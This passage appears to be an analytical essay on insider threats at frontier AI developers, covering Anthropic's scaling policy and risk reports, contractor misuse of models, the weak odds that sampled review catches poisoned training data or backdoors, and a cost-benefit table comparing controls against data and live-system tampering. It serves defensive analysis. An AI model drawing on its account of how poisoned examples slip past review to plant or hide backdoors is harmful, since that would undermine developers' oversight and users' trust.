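Anthropic's longer-term aims go further. The February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, developers should be able to restrain every insider, including the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following it alone. It plans to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people and models.

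Anthropic's current roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for those records and 1 July 2027 for the general hardening. It also says AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, the records would be ready barely in time and some of the hardening would be late.

In 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. In August, the company's after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

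That month's risk report also described contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. They took no weights and reached no customer data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks before an outside tip alerted the company, which then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Faster detection would therefore have helped far more than a faster response.

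In October, Anthropic said it had stopped routinely reviewing a sample of its post-training data because the review had found nothing that its existing checks missed. Stopping may well have been a good budget decision, but the result is weak evidence that the data was clean, because the review covered only a sample and looked for conflicts with the company's published principles for Claude. If reviewers read one example in a thousand, they would have only a 22% chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned ones, and they might not recognise one if they saw it. In a February statement that NDTV quoted, Anthropic said it expected backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

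Other companies' public frameworks are less specific about staff. Delaney and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that safeguards must withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. The passage they cite from Google DeepMind is about models that might undermine human control rather than about staff.

Delaney and colleagues propose a standard report on the risks of models that companies use internally. For insiders, it would cover means, motive and opportunity, with approximate counts of the employees and contractors at each level of access. It would also include the results of security tests that simulate an insider working with a foreign intelligence service. This part would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use the details.

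Such reports already have a legal basis, but a limited one. Laws in California and New York require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, but set no minimum standard for safeguards. The European code of practice requires its signatories to protect against insider threats.

The proposal fits theft and misuse better than covert alterations. Its evidence on means compares internal models with public ones to see how much extra help an insider would get with a weapon or a cyberattack, but someone who edits a prompt doesn't need that help. Updating a system prompt also would not by itself trigger a new report. That is reasonable for routine edits, and a serious unauthorised edit should still trigger one as a security incident. The annex would be more useful if it also included how many people can change each part of a model on their own and how many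 planted changes the company's reviewers caught.

### If nobody knows the probabilities

This arithmetic depends on the yearly chance of data tampering, which nobody knows and past experience can't settle. If five companies had each gone four years without a case, that record would rule out only a yearly chance above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a chance above 0.4%, the point at which the order of the two controls reverses, would take about 750 company-years without a case. Both figures assume that the companies would have noticed any tampering.

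The larger threat still matters when its probability is uncertain. Suppose a company thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The expected saving depends on the average, 0.37%, which makes the data control worth 0.74 units a year, compared with 0.2 if the company used only the middle figure. Most of the 0.74 comes from the highest estimate.

Some choices work well across the whole range. Suppose a third control costs the same as each of the other two and stops 50% of live-system tampering and 15% of data tampering. The table shows how much each control would save in a year.

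| Yearly chance of data tampering | Live-system control | Data control | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 0.4% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 10.00 | 8.00 |

The shared control is never the worst of the three and always saves at least 64% as much as the best one. The live-system control can save as little as 8% of what the best one saves, and the data control less than 3%. The shared control's results depend on it working reasonably well. If it stopped only 20% of live-system tampering and 5% of data tampering, it would be the worst choice at a yearly chance of 0.4%.

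A cheap live-system control is also a safe purchase. If it cost a fifth as much as the data control, it would come first in every row of the table except the last, where the company should still buy it after five rounds of data protection. Expensive data filters are riskier because they could be the best purchase available at a yearly chance of 5% but would save almost nothing at 0.01%. A company could therefore reasonably keep its training data now and wait for better evidence before paying to filter it more strictly.
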